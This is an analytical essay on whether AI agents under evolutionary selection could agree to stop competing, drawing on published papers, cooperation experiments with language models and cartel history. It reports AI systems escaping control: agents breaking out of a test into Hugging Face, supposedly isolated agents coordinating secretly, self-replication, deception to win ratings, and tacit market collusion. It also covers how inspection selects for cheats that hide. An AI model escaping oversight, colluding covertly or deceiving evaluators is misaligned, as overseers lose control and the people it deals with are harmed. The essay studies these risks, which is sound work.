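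But some cheats may be harder to catch. If 1% of them can hide well enough to cut their risk from 5% to 0.5%, they grow slightly faster than the honest agents while the other cheats decline. After 100 generations they make up about half of all cheats, and after about 145 the total number of cheats starts to rise. Inspection has then selected for cheats that it rarely catches, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes a 2026 paper on AI evolution. In the summary, three researchers warn that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help AI systems escape it.

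Unlike an antibiotic, inspectors with foresight can look for new ways that cheats could hide before the cheats find them, and can change their own methods without warning. They can also aim to remove every cheat while there are only a few, so that none are left to evolve. But smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have ever eradicated, which suggests that removing every cheat may be hard.

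### Agents that never joined

Even if no member of a pact cheats, the pact might still face agents that someone builds later. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers make unselfish AIs, others will make selfish ones that outcompete them. Suppose a million people and companies can build a capable agent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance every year of releasing one that ignores the pact. The chance that at least one does is about 63% in the first year and more than 99.99% over ten years.

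The main reply is that a newcomer starts with almost nothing. It needs computers and electricity, and if pact members own nearly all of them, they can refuse to supply any agent that hasn't made a verifiable commitment. Members could also regulate the creation of new agents from the start, much as Alanya's fishers used licences to regulate who could fish. These controls fail if a newcomer can steal computing power faster than the owners notice, or if a member secretly helps it.

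Newcomers would be less dangerous if intelligent agents tended to arrive at the same values. Assadi gives several reasons why they might. Many moral disagreements may really be about facts, which better research could settle. There may be moral truths that careful inquirers would discover, or people's values might turn out to agree after enough reflection. Hendrycks replies that anyone relying on moral truth for safety has to assume that it exists, that reason can find it, that it is good for humans, and that AIs will act on it. He thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all four assumptions.

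### Pacts that compete with each other

Several pacts might each fully enforce their rules among their own members and still compete with one another. Hendrycks warns that selection between groups encourages kindness within a group and viciousness towards outsiders, as among chimpanzees. Competition between pacts could also erode what they exist to protect. Suppose resources grow by 5% a year when an agent reinvests everything. One pact lets its members spend a tenth of that growth on things they value, and another allows only a fiftieth. The first grows by 4.5% a year and the second by 4.9%. If they start out equal, the stricter pact is about 46 times as rich after a thousand years.

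The best reply is that pacts can also make agreements with each other, and that five parties can agree more easily than five million. Selection is also weak when there are only a few large units. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich treat the growth of empires and societies as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because it involves no clear reproduction. But a difference in growth rates can decide which of two pacts controls the future. The pacts would have to agree before that happened, and the obstacles that Fearon identified, private information and the lack of binding promises, could still prevent them from doing so.

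Enforcement can't stop drift, because every member goes along with the change. In AI systems, error correction and resets to earlier copies could undo some drift. Assadi also suggests that if people no longer died of old age, leaders wouldn't have to hand over power to successors who disagreed with them. These methods work best for members who already know what they want to preserve.

### Assadi's lower bound

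Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central ruler. A strong defensive advantage would let communities ignore their competitors, as the sea may have protected foragers in the Andaman Islands from farmers who could not yet reach them.

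If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability must be at least as high as the probability that all three are missing. Assadi expresses this as a product:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers. If, for illustration, the three conditions have probabilities of 60%, 70% and 50%, the product is 21%. Being 99% sure that any one condition fails would be enough to bring the product below 1%, and so would being 79% sure that each fails given that the earlier ones hold. Assadi wants to show that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without beliefs of this kind. The chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first also lowers the estimate. If that chance is 20%, 21% becomes about 17%.

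Whatever stopped countries from forming a world government, such as deep distrust, might also stop them from coordinating in other ways. Someone who is optimistic about coordination in general should therefore be less optimistic about it in a world where attempts at world government have already failed.

The product is only a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, because each condition makes it possible to avoid that future but doesn't guarantee it. A world government might last a million years, a small fraction of the time that Earth can support life, and then split into rival states. Cheats, newcomers, rival pacts and drift can all make an arrangement fail after it has begun. If there were a 10% chance of such a failure whenever at least one condition held, the probability in the example would rise from 21% to about 29%.

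Supporters of patient competition would reject the premise that only a government, a pact or strong defences could work, because values can survive without these if agents compete equally well whatever their values. Assadi discusses patient strategies mainly as a way for a group to survive until defence becomes strong. Someone who thinks patience alone has a 30% chance of being enough should reduce the 21% to about 15%. The inequality is most useful for identifying which of a person's assumptions makes them optimistic.

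### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published the 2026 paper on AI evolution in the journal PNAS in April. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They argue that an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. One example is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites that lived on those parasites.

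Boudry and Friederich had already drawn a similar distinction in their criticism of Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, since dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of puppies. Breeders often kill or refuse to breed from dogs that attack people, so selection has made many breeds gentle. They argue that selection favours selfishness when nobody is guiding it, whereas AI developers, customers and regulators are choosing which systems to copy. Market competition need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. They add that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AIs to be lethal.

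Müller and his co-authors reply that farmers bred animals for traits that had little to do with escaping. AI developers select for intelligence, which could make escape easier. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming any harder to control. Chess programs are weak evidence about modern agents, because an agent that writes code and operates computers has many more ways to escape than a program that only chooses moves on a board.

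Boudry agrees that self-replicating AIs would be dangerous in the wild and very hard to eradicate, and he expects some to get loose eventually, through accident or malice. But he thinks loyal, domesticated AIs would hunt them down, just as defenders have contained computer viruses for decades. Predators and parasites rarely wipe out their prey or hosts. He concedes that early humans exterminated several large animals, but points out that those animals were no match for humans in intelligence, whereas escaped AIs would face intelligent opponents. This is a version of the coalition reply, and it depends on the defenders being capable and loyal.

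PNAS published a short version of Boudry's case, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that people can test complex AI systems only by watching their behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but warn that such abilities could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Since the worst outcome might be the collapse of human society, they want regulators to act before the danger is certain.

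Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that excessive caution also does harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. He argues that a language model's apparent deception serves no interest of its own, because whether it gets copied doesn't depend on fooling anyone. But Hendrycks had already described how copying could depend on deception. If developers keep the models that users rate most highly, a model that only appears useful may do better than an honest one.

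A commenter on Boudry's essay raised a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Agents can therefore evade human control without generations of selection for selfishness. The incident undermines Boudry's picture of AI systems that do nothing until someone asks, though it isn't evidence that selection has begun.

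The two sides disagree less about policy than about the danger. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, while Müller and his co-authors think humans must have complete, central control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in another PNAS letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that regulators also need a measurable way to tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to require such controls.

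### Whose foresight?

Most of this exchange concerns human foresight, which Boudry expects to come from many separate people. He compares AI companies and their customers to the thousands of breeders who shaped dogs and crops without any central plan, and thinks their differing tastes make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. Many separate choices may produce variety, but they can't enforce a ban on self-replicating agents, because a single careless or malicious developer could release one. The call for complete control takes this problem into account, but no government has anything like that power over software.

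Müller and his co-authors treat the foresight of AI systems mainly as an added danger. Organisms must wait for useful mutations, but an AI could improve itself by design and pass the improvements on. Selection would then act on better variants and could be much faster.

In the final part of *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich draw the opposite conclusion. They ask why superintelligent AIs would submit to a blind and bumbling process when they could design their own successors. They present this as speculation, but it is the closest either side comes to the idea that AI agents might suspend selection themselves.

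The argument is persuasive for a single AI with no rivals. But among many AIs, one that plans its successors very carefully can still lose ground to a rival that plans for faster growth. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge a similar problem in markets, where competition can lead to results that no company intended. To escape this competition, the AIs would need to limit one another's growth as well as direct their own, and each would have to trust that the others weren't secretly preparing to defect.

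## How today's AI agents behave when cooperation can be exploited

Researchers have begun to test language models in games where everyone gains from cooperation but a cheater can gain more. To suspend selection, agents would have to reach cooperation, sustain it while cheating is profitable, and resist defectors who arrive later. They would also have to anticipate selection, which means noticing which kinds of agent are multiplying and acting on it. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on the first three abilities, but almost none on whether agents can anticipate selection.

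Early models were mostly cooperative. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models cooperated at least as much as a typical human player in the prisoner's dilemma. Another experiment found GPT-4 unusually unforgiving. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating.

Groups did less well. GovSim, a 2024 simulation, gave several agents a shared resource that would run out if they took too much. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents overused it. Also in 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes applied selection to agents playing a game in which each could give something up to benefit another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cooperative model in that experiment, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o, according to *Evolutionary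 Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026). Zúñiga Bolívar's own tests of newer models, in a different game, ranked an OpenAI model first, so such rankings may not hold for the next generation of models.

### Getting cooperation started

Newer models cooperate much less when they are playing for themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each model was told to maximise its own points. When the models played a game only once, all the recent ones defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

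The researchers then tested four changes to the rules. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In another, players changed partners every round but could see a record of each new partner's past moves. In the other two, players could appoint a mediator or sign a contract.

A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators score 2 each, two defectors score 1 each, and a lone defector scores 3 while its victim scores 0. Suppose the mediator will cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Two players who delegate then get 2 each, and a player who delegates alone gets what it would have got by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting. A contract works by transferring points between players. If a lone defector must give its victim 1.5 points,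 it ends up with 1.5, less than the 2 it would have got by cooperating.

The agents had to write the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what everyone gets if all cooperate. They also calculated what would happen over 1,000 steps of selection in which the models with better scores became more common.

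| Rules | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no additions | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of their own past games | 0.32 | not calculated |
| New partners, with a record that also covers their past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made outcomes in the plain game slightly worse, because it removed the few agents that still cooperated. Under the other rules, it removed agents that cheated unprofitably or failed to use a good contract, and cooperation became nearly complete. This is good evidence for the hopeful view that capable agents can agree not to race, because the models were instructed to be selfish and most of them still cooperated once the rules rewarded it.

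But the experimenters guaranteed that the mediator kept its promise and that the payments went through. Real agents would have to arrange both for themselves. Repeated play also reached 0.99 and needs no enforcer, but it relies on meeting the same partners again, and AI agents in a large population would often have to deal with strangers. When partners changed, the agents did poorly even though they could look up each other's records. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

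Tewolde and colleagues also prove that cooperation can be stable under repeated play, mediation, contracts and the fuller kind of record. Universal defection remains stable too, so the rules make a pact possible but don't guarantee one. The researchers did not test agents built specifically to exploit the rules, leaving that for later work.

### How soon the game may end

Cooperation in repeated games depends on how much future play is at stake. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Their agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators score 3 each, two defectors score 1 each, and a lone defector scores 5 while the other player scores 0. After each round, the match ended with a fixed probability, which the researchers told the models.

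If a match has probability p of ending after each round, it lasts 1/p rounds on average. Against an opponent that cooperates until it meets a defection and then defects forever, cooperating throughout earns 3 points per round, or 3/p on average. Defecting throughout earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4 + 1/p on average. Cooperation earns more as long as p is below one half. At a 10% chance of ending, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. At 25%, the figures are 12 and 8. At 75%, defecting earns more, about 5.3 points against 4.

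The researchers put two copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini into a population with ten kinds of simple program, also two of each. After every phase, types with higher average scores gained places at the expense of the others. The two language models responded to the changing odds very differently:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
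|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

When the chance of a match ending was 25%, every type kept its two places throughout. At 75%, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third of five phases. Gemini grew from two of the 24 places to 16, and the other eight went to a program that defects in the first round of every match.

Defecting served Gemini's own interests, but its success lowered scores across the population. Two agents that both defect score 1 each per round, instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. By the last phase, 15 of each Gemini agent's 23 opponents were copies of itself, and the copies mostly defected against each other. GPT-4o mini would have kept a pact under those conditions and disappeared because of it. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may account for some of the details, but a gap between 2% and 96% is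 too large to dismiss as chance.

The language models cooperated more when matches were likely to last longer. In a tournament where each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, the researchers added Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini and GPT-4o mini, along with a random player and a program that tries to work out its opponent's strategy. All three language models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Each type of player began with four places, and Claude finished with five, Gemini with six and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude and GPT-4o mini both cooperated about 96% of the time, so how often an agent cooperates doesn't by itself determine whether it survives.

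These are old models, but the arithmetic applies to any agent that cares only about its own score. An agent that could win control of everything with one move would have the same incentives as a player whose match is about to end. Its good behaviour over thousands of ordinary dealings would be weak evidence of what it would do then.

### Cooperators among aggressors

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied invasion in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three styles of prompt. The researchers turned these into programs and made populations of 12 agents. Every agent played every other for 1,000 rounds. The researchers then copied one agent, with high scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy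 replaced an agent picked at random. They repeated this process until only one attitude was left.

If attitude made no difference, aggressors who started with a third of the places would take over in a third of the runs. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both studies also tried a population that began with eight aggressors out of 12, and a version with errors, in which each move had a 10% chance of coming out as its opposite. The table gives the share of runs that ended with nothing but aggressors, from the lowest result to the highest across models and prompts:

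| | A third aggressive | A third aggressive, with errors | Two thirds aggressive | Two thirds aggressive, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Willis and colleagues, older models | 4–19% | 15–37% | 35–66% | 41–63% |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, newer models | 2–27% | 14–40% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Cooperators usually did well because they retaliated. Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies behaved like tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. This made them closer to Dawkins's retaliators than to his doves, and an aggressor could exploit them only once before they responded.

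Whether GPT-4o's basic cooperative strategy outscores its aggressive one depends on how many agents use each. Cooperators averaged 3.00 points a round against each other, and aggressors averaged 1.81 against each other. When a cooperator met an aggressor, the cooperator averaged 1.55 and the aggressor 2.09. In a population of 12 with only these two types, cooperators score higher if there are at most eight aggressors. With nine, the cooperators meet each other too rarely to make up for their losses. These strategies gave the worst result in the experiments without errors, where aggressors took over the population 66% of the time when they started with eight members. So a cooperative group can hold off a minority of aggressors, but a few cooperators in a hostile population may be unable to grow in number.

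When the three attitudes started equal, all 12 of Zúñiga Bolívar's combinations of model and prompt ended in aggression more often with errors than without. In a game without errors, a sudden defection is surely an attempt to exploit. Once any defection might be an accident, a strategy can invite exploitation by forgiving too readily or start a feud by retaliating too readily. AI agents with imperfect information about each other would face the same difficulty.

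Aggressors also became more dangerous when one style of prompt had each model criticise and rewrite its strategy. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the aggressors' average scores against the three attitudes from 1.0–1.9 points a round to 2.4–2.8, and their rate of takeover from a two-thirds majority from 12% to 59%. Both Gemini models also showed large increases, while GPT-5.4 Mini's rate rose only from 22% to 28%. The improved aggressors cooperated much more often, so they would be harder to tell from loyal members than invaders that always defect.

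Still, four aggressors in a population of 12 are hardly rare newcomers, and an attitude that died out could never return. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) comes closer to the case of a few committed cheats, adding persistent defectors to a five-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell from 95% to 83% among GPT-5.5 agents and from 78% to 65% among GLM-4.7 agents. Those rates include the defectors' own moves, which account for part of the fall. Cooperation didn't collapse, but five rounds are too few to tell whether it would have lasted.

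### Groups of four and groups of 64

Retaliation works well between two players because it hurts only the cheat, but in a large group, an agent that stops contributing in protest hurts everyone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects cooperation among 512 simulated users, each with an AI assistant. The assistants followed strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the strategies came from prompts asking for selfish behaviour and half from prompts asking for behaviour that would benefit the group.

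The assistants played in groups of four or 64. They could not talk, and saw only how many members had cooperated in the previous round. Users then compared results and tended to copy the model and instruction that had earned more. Occasionally a user switched at random, so an instruction that had disappeared could come back. The researchers ran each experiment for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times.

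There were three games. In the first, members could pay into a fund that doubled the money and divided it equally. In the second, the group avoided a disaster if at least half of its members contributed. In the third, members harvested a resource that regrew unless they took too much. In the table, 0% welfare means the group got the worst possible total, and 100% means it got the best.

| | Users with a cooperative instruction, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users with a cooperative instruction, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
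|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the shared fund, a member who pays in one unit gets back two divided by the size of the group, which is half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The member's net loss from contributing therefore nearly doubles, while the benefit to the group stays the same. Small groups also differ more from one another. Some happen to contain only cooperative assistants, and these groups do so well that other users copy them. Nearly every group of 64 is mixed, and the selfish members of each earn more than the cooperative ones.

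This helps explain why cooperation usually survived selection in Zúñiga Bolívar's study but usually didn't in the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied. Zúñiga Bolívar's agents met in pairs and knew exactly who had cheated them. Alanya's fishers could also see who was fishing in whose spot, but the assistants in the large groups had no names. The result for large groups is probably the better guide to a race among many AI agents, unless those agents can identify cheats.

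The experiment also bears on Boudry's reply to Hendrycks. Boudry expects users and companies to act like dog breeders and choose well-behaved AIs. In these simulations, people did all the choosing and nobody wanted a bad outcome, but each user copied whatever worked for other users, and the shared fund ended up almost worthless. Dog breeders might make similar choices if their dogs harmed only other people.

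The assistants had no way to make an agreement, so their failure doesn't show that agents would fail to reach one if they could. But it suggests that a pact among many parties can't rely on good intentions and occasional checks of the total. Willis and colleagues conclude that populations of such agents would need reputations, ways to communicate or limits on what agents can do.

### A habit of paying the fair share

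A group can also cooperate for reasons largely unrelated to its situation. Huynh and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20 and a large Qwen model in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, each player keeps their remaining units. If it falls short, there is some chance that all the players lose everything.

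With an equal split, each player contributes 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 36 when the risk of disaster is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. Contributing is therefore worthwhile for the group only when the risk is above one half.

Four of the five models contributed about the equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, even though contributing then had no benefit. When the researchers asked separately, several models could identify which choice would earn more, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed about the same.

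The prompts may have encouraged this by calling the pool a climate account, using the word "must" about reaching the target, and alluding twice to an equal split. However, more neutral wording made little difference. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the pointless contributions. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and the fair share at high risk.

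This contrasts with Tewolde and colleagues. Recent models almost always defected when the prompt told them to maximise their own points, and contributed almost automatically when it gave them no goal. The games also differ, but neither result should be taken as the models' natural character, because an experiment that suggests the answer mostly tests how models respond to suggestions.

Agents that contribute reflexively are easy to exploit. Some models were grouped with five scripted partners that never contributed, so the group could not reach its target. None of these models responded by contributing nothing, and two kept contributing after the outcome was certain. In groups that mixed two models, one agent that stopped contributing in the final round could make an otherwise successful group miss the target.

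Which agents selection favoured depended on whom they were competing with. Suppose the risk is 90%, and five players contribute 20 each while the sixth contributes 18. The pool reaches 118 and falls short of its target. The five can expect to keep 2 units each, and the sixth 2.2. If these six are the whole population, the sixth player has the highest score and others will copy it, even though it made the group fail. In a larger population, members of successful groups keep 20, so the sixth player's score is low by comparison. Huynh and colleagues found this pattern when they calculated selection from the models' actual scores. In a population of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, it favoured a model that contributed exactly the fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

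A pact that included every agent would be like the population of six, because there would be no successful pact elsewhere against which shirkers would compare poorly. This is a version of the worry that a singleton has no rivals to keep it working well.

### Writing programs for rivals to read

Program equilibrium, in which agents read one another's code before acting, was long studied only in theory. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could put it into practice. They first used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to read each program and predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced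 all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

That is impressive for a model from 2025, and it partly resolves the doubt about transparency, at least for short programs. But an agent that relied on these predictions would misjudge about one program in eight, and a program written to defect in the eleventh round would pass the test. FairBot avoids such mistakes because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate.

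The researchers then had Kimi K2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their points, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third set to deceive when it helped. Over ten stages, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The programs could also read each other's code while playing.

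Deceptive agents tried feints and looked for weaknesses, but didn't do much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents lost a few points to the other kinds of agents, and often wrote defences against the tricks they had seen. The programs read each other's code most in the first stage. Afterwards they relied more on the record of play, and in the prisoner's dilemma most became simple variants of tit for tat.

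Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to work out which agents selection would favour. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, and the starting mix determined which prevailed. In the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, agents that simply maximised points displaced both other kinds.

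This is less encouraging than the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, in which every population with full transparency ended in cooperation. They chose programs designed to use transparency well. Kimi K2 had to write its own, and it had little reason to write anything like FairBot when tit for tat was nearly as good. Access to a rival's code helps only if agents write programs that use it to decide whether to cooperate.

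### Firms that stop competing on price

Markets also provide evidence, because firms that keep prices high have in effect agreed not to compete on price. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews research showing that even simple learning programs, setting prices independently and without communicating, can settle on prices above the competitive level. How long those prices last depends on the timing of the programs' moves and on what they can observe.

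Language models can do something similar. In a 2024 experiment that *Institutional AI* set out to replicate, models ran firms that decided how much to produce of several goods. The models kept a memory of earlier rounds but couldn't talk to each other. They still divided the markets, with each firm specialising instead of competing in all of them.

So agents can sometimes escape wasteful competition without an explicit pact. From the customers' side, the same behaviour is collusion. The example also shows that cooperation doesn't necessarily benefit everyone, since the agents may avoid a race at the expense of the people they deal with.

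Dividing a market is easier than suspending selection, because a few firms that meet repeatedly can each tell when a rival enters their territory. A new firm with no share to protect would have a strong incentive to undercut them. The arrangement would then depend on whether the incumbents could punish the newcomer or buy it off.

### Do agents see selection coming?

In the experiments described so far, the agents had little chance to think about the selection acting on them. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their total score and gave them the rules, the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and the history of play, but didn't tell them that high scorers would multiply. In the 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues, the models wrote their strategies once, and selection then acted on the finished programs. Tewolde and colleagues calculated the effects of selection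 from scores the models had already earned.

Payne and Alloui-Cros did find that their models reasoned about the future. Many of the almost 32,000 short explanations of moves they collected discussed how long the match might last or what strategy the opponent was using. A model that can do this might also reason about selection. But planning for the next few rounds of one match is a smaller task than noticing that a whole population is changing and persuading rivals to stop the change.

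The 75% tournament illustrates the difference. If the Gemini agents had known that they would soon make up most of the population, they might have looked for a way to recognise and cooperate with each other. They would then have scored 3 a round in most of their matches instead of about 1. But they could hardly have tried, because matches often ended after one round and they had no information about who their opponents were.

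To test this directly, researchers could tell agents that successful types will multiply and that some of what the agents value will be lost as a result. They could let the agents negotiate limits on copying that require real sacrifices from those who accept them, and later add agents that had never agreed. It would be useful to measure whether the original agents raised the danger without a hint, and whether their limits held after the newcomers arrived.

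Even that test would leave out important features of a real race. An agent that gets ahead in these games can't use its lead to disable its rivals, buy more computers or change the rules. The agents also pursue points because a researcher told them to. Real agents would pursue whatever goals their training gave them, and one with locust values might refuse a bargain that every agent in these experiments would accept. Most of the 2026 studies also used smaller, cheaper models, which companies may run in large numbers but which aren't necessarily the ones that would negotiate over the future.

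### Copies are not rivals

Agents have also coordinated outside games that researchers designed to test coordination. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August inquiry in which METR and the research group Redwood Research found that many supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and acted together.

Those agents worked for one operator, so they are weak evidence about pacts between competitors. They had no separate owners to betray and did not have to divide what they won between rival sets of values. Their case does show that separating agents may not stop them from coordinating, which makes it more plausible that rivals could find a way to communicate. It does not show whether agents would keep their promises if they had different things to gain. The same caution applies to every experiment in which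 a model plays only against copies of itself.

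## What cartels, treaties and birth rates show about defectors and newcomers

Humans are the only foresighted agents with a long record of trying to restrain competition among themselves. Rival firms have agreed not to undercut one another, and governments have agreed to stop making profitable chemicals. Some of these pacts collapsed within a year, while others lasted decades. People have also limited their reproduction without any pact, by choosing to have small families.

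### How cartels end

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, like Dawkins's ring of garage owners. Most cartels are illegal, so members can't sue a cheat and have to enforce the agreement themselves. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and the longest lasted 29.

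| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation by the authorities | 49 | 7.8 |
| A member confessed in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growth of producers outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating by members | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Governments broke up most of these cartels, a threat that a pact among AI agents might not face. The amnesty cases are closer to ordinary defection. The first member to confess can escape punishment, so a firm that no longer gains from a cartel has good reason to betray it. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a vitamins cartel, gave evidence about another in methionine, an animal feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices, because Monsanto had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled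 the entire world market.

The 81 cartels operated for a combined 654 years. Cheating and outside producers ended 13 of them, a risk of about 2% a year. If that risk stayed constant and nothing else could end a pact, the pact would have an even chance of lasting about 35 years. Counting the amnesty cases as defections raises the risk to about 4.6% a year and shortens that period to 15 years. Even at 2% a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about two in a billion, so either rate would be far too high for a pact meant to protect values indefinitely.

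These rates are rough, because the sample contains only cartels the authorities caught. Many very short ones probably left no trace, and the best-hidden ones may still be running. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), an earlier review of many studies, put the average life of a cartel at about five years. Many broke up in less than a year, while some lasted for decades.

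The review also covers detailed histories of cartels in 19 industries. The arrival of new firms ended just over a third of the episodes, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. Broader statistical studies attribute between 24% and 59% of break-ups to cheating, but they count open disagreements between members as cheating. The detailed histories are probably more reliable because they can separate the two.

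Newcomers are dangerous because a successful cartel attracts them. High prices make it profitable for outsiders to start producing, and the cartel's members have promised not to compete by cutting prices. In the market for vitamin B6, Chinese producers went from 3% of world sales in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up the following year. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the nineteenth century, but each attempt failed within a year or two because others could too easily start making salt.

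### Why cheating is rarely fatal

Many long-lived cartels survived occasional cheating by their members. A firm whose sales fall can't always tell whether a rival has secretly cut prices or customers are buying less. If it retaliates, it may start a price war even though no one cheated. Most cartels therefore exchanged sales figures, sometimes through a trade association or an outside auditor.

A third of the 81 cartels also had a compensation scheme. In the citric acid cartel, if a company sold more than its quota one year, the next year it had to buy from a company that had sold less than its quota. Nobody had to prove that the company had meant to cheat. In any given year, cartels with such schemes were about a seventh as likely as those without to break up through defection, disagreement or new entry. Cartels whose members retaliated against cheats were up to four times as likely to break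 up in these ways, though this estimate is less certain.

This seems to conflict with the success of Dawkins's retaliators and of tit for tat. Part of the explanation may be that cartels already in trouble are more likely to retaliate. But retaliation also works less well when players make errors, as it did in the experiments with language models, and firms are often unsure what their rivals have done. AI agents that are similarly unsure might do better to agree on repayments in advance.

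The threat of punishment still matters. When war cut off a German bromine cartel's exports, the American company Dow realised the Germans could no longer punish it and began selling in regions it had agreed to leave to them. Firms close to bankruptcy are also hard to punish, because they may not survive for long. In years when a member's earnings didn't cover its interest payments, a cartel was more than three times as likely to break up. An AI agent that expected its owner to replace it next month would have a similarly short horizon, unless it cared what happened to its successors.

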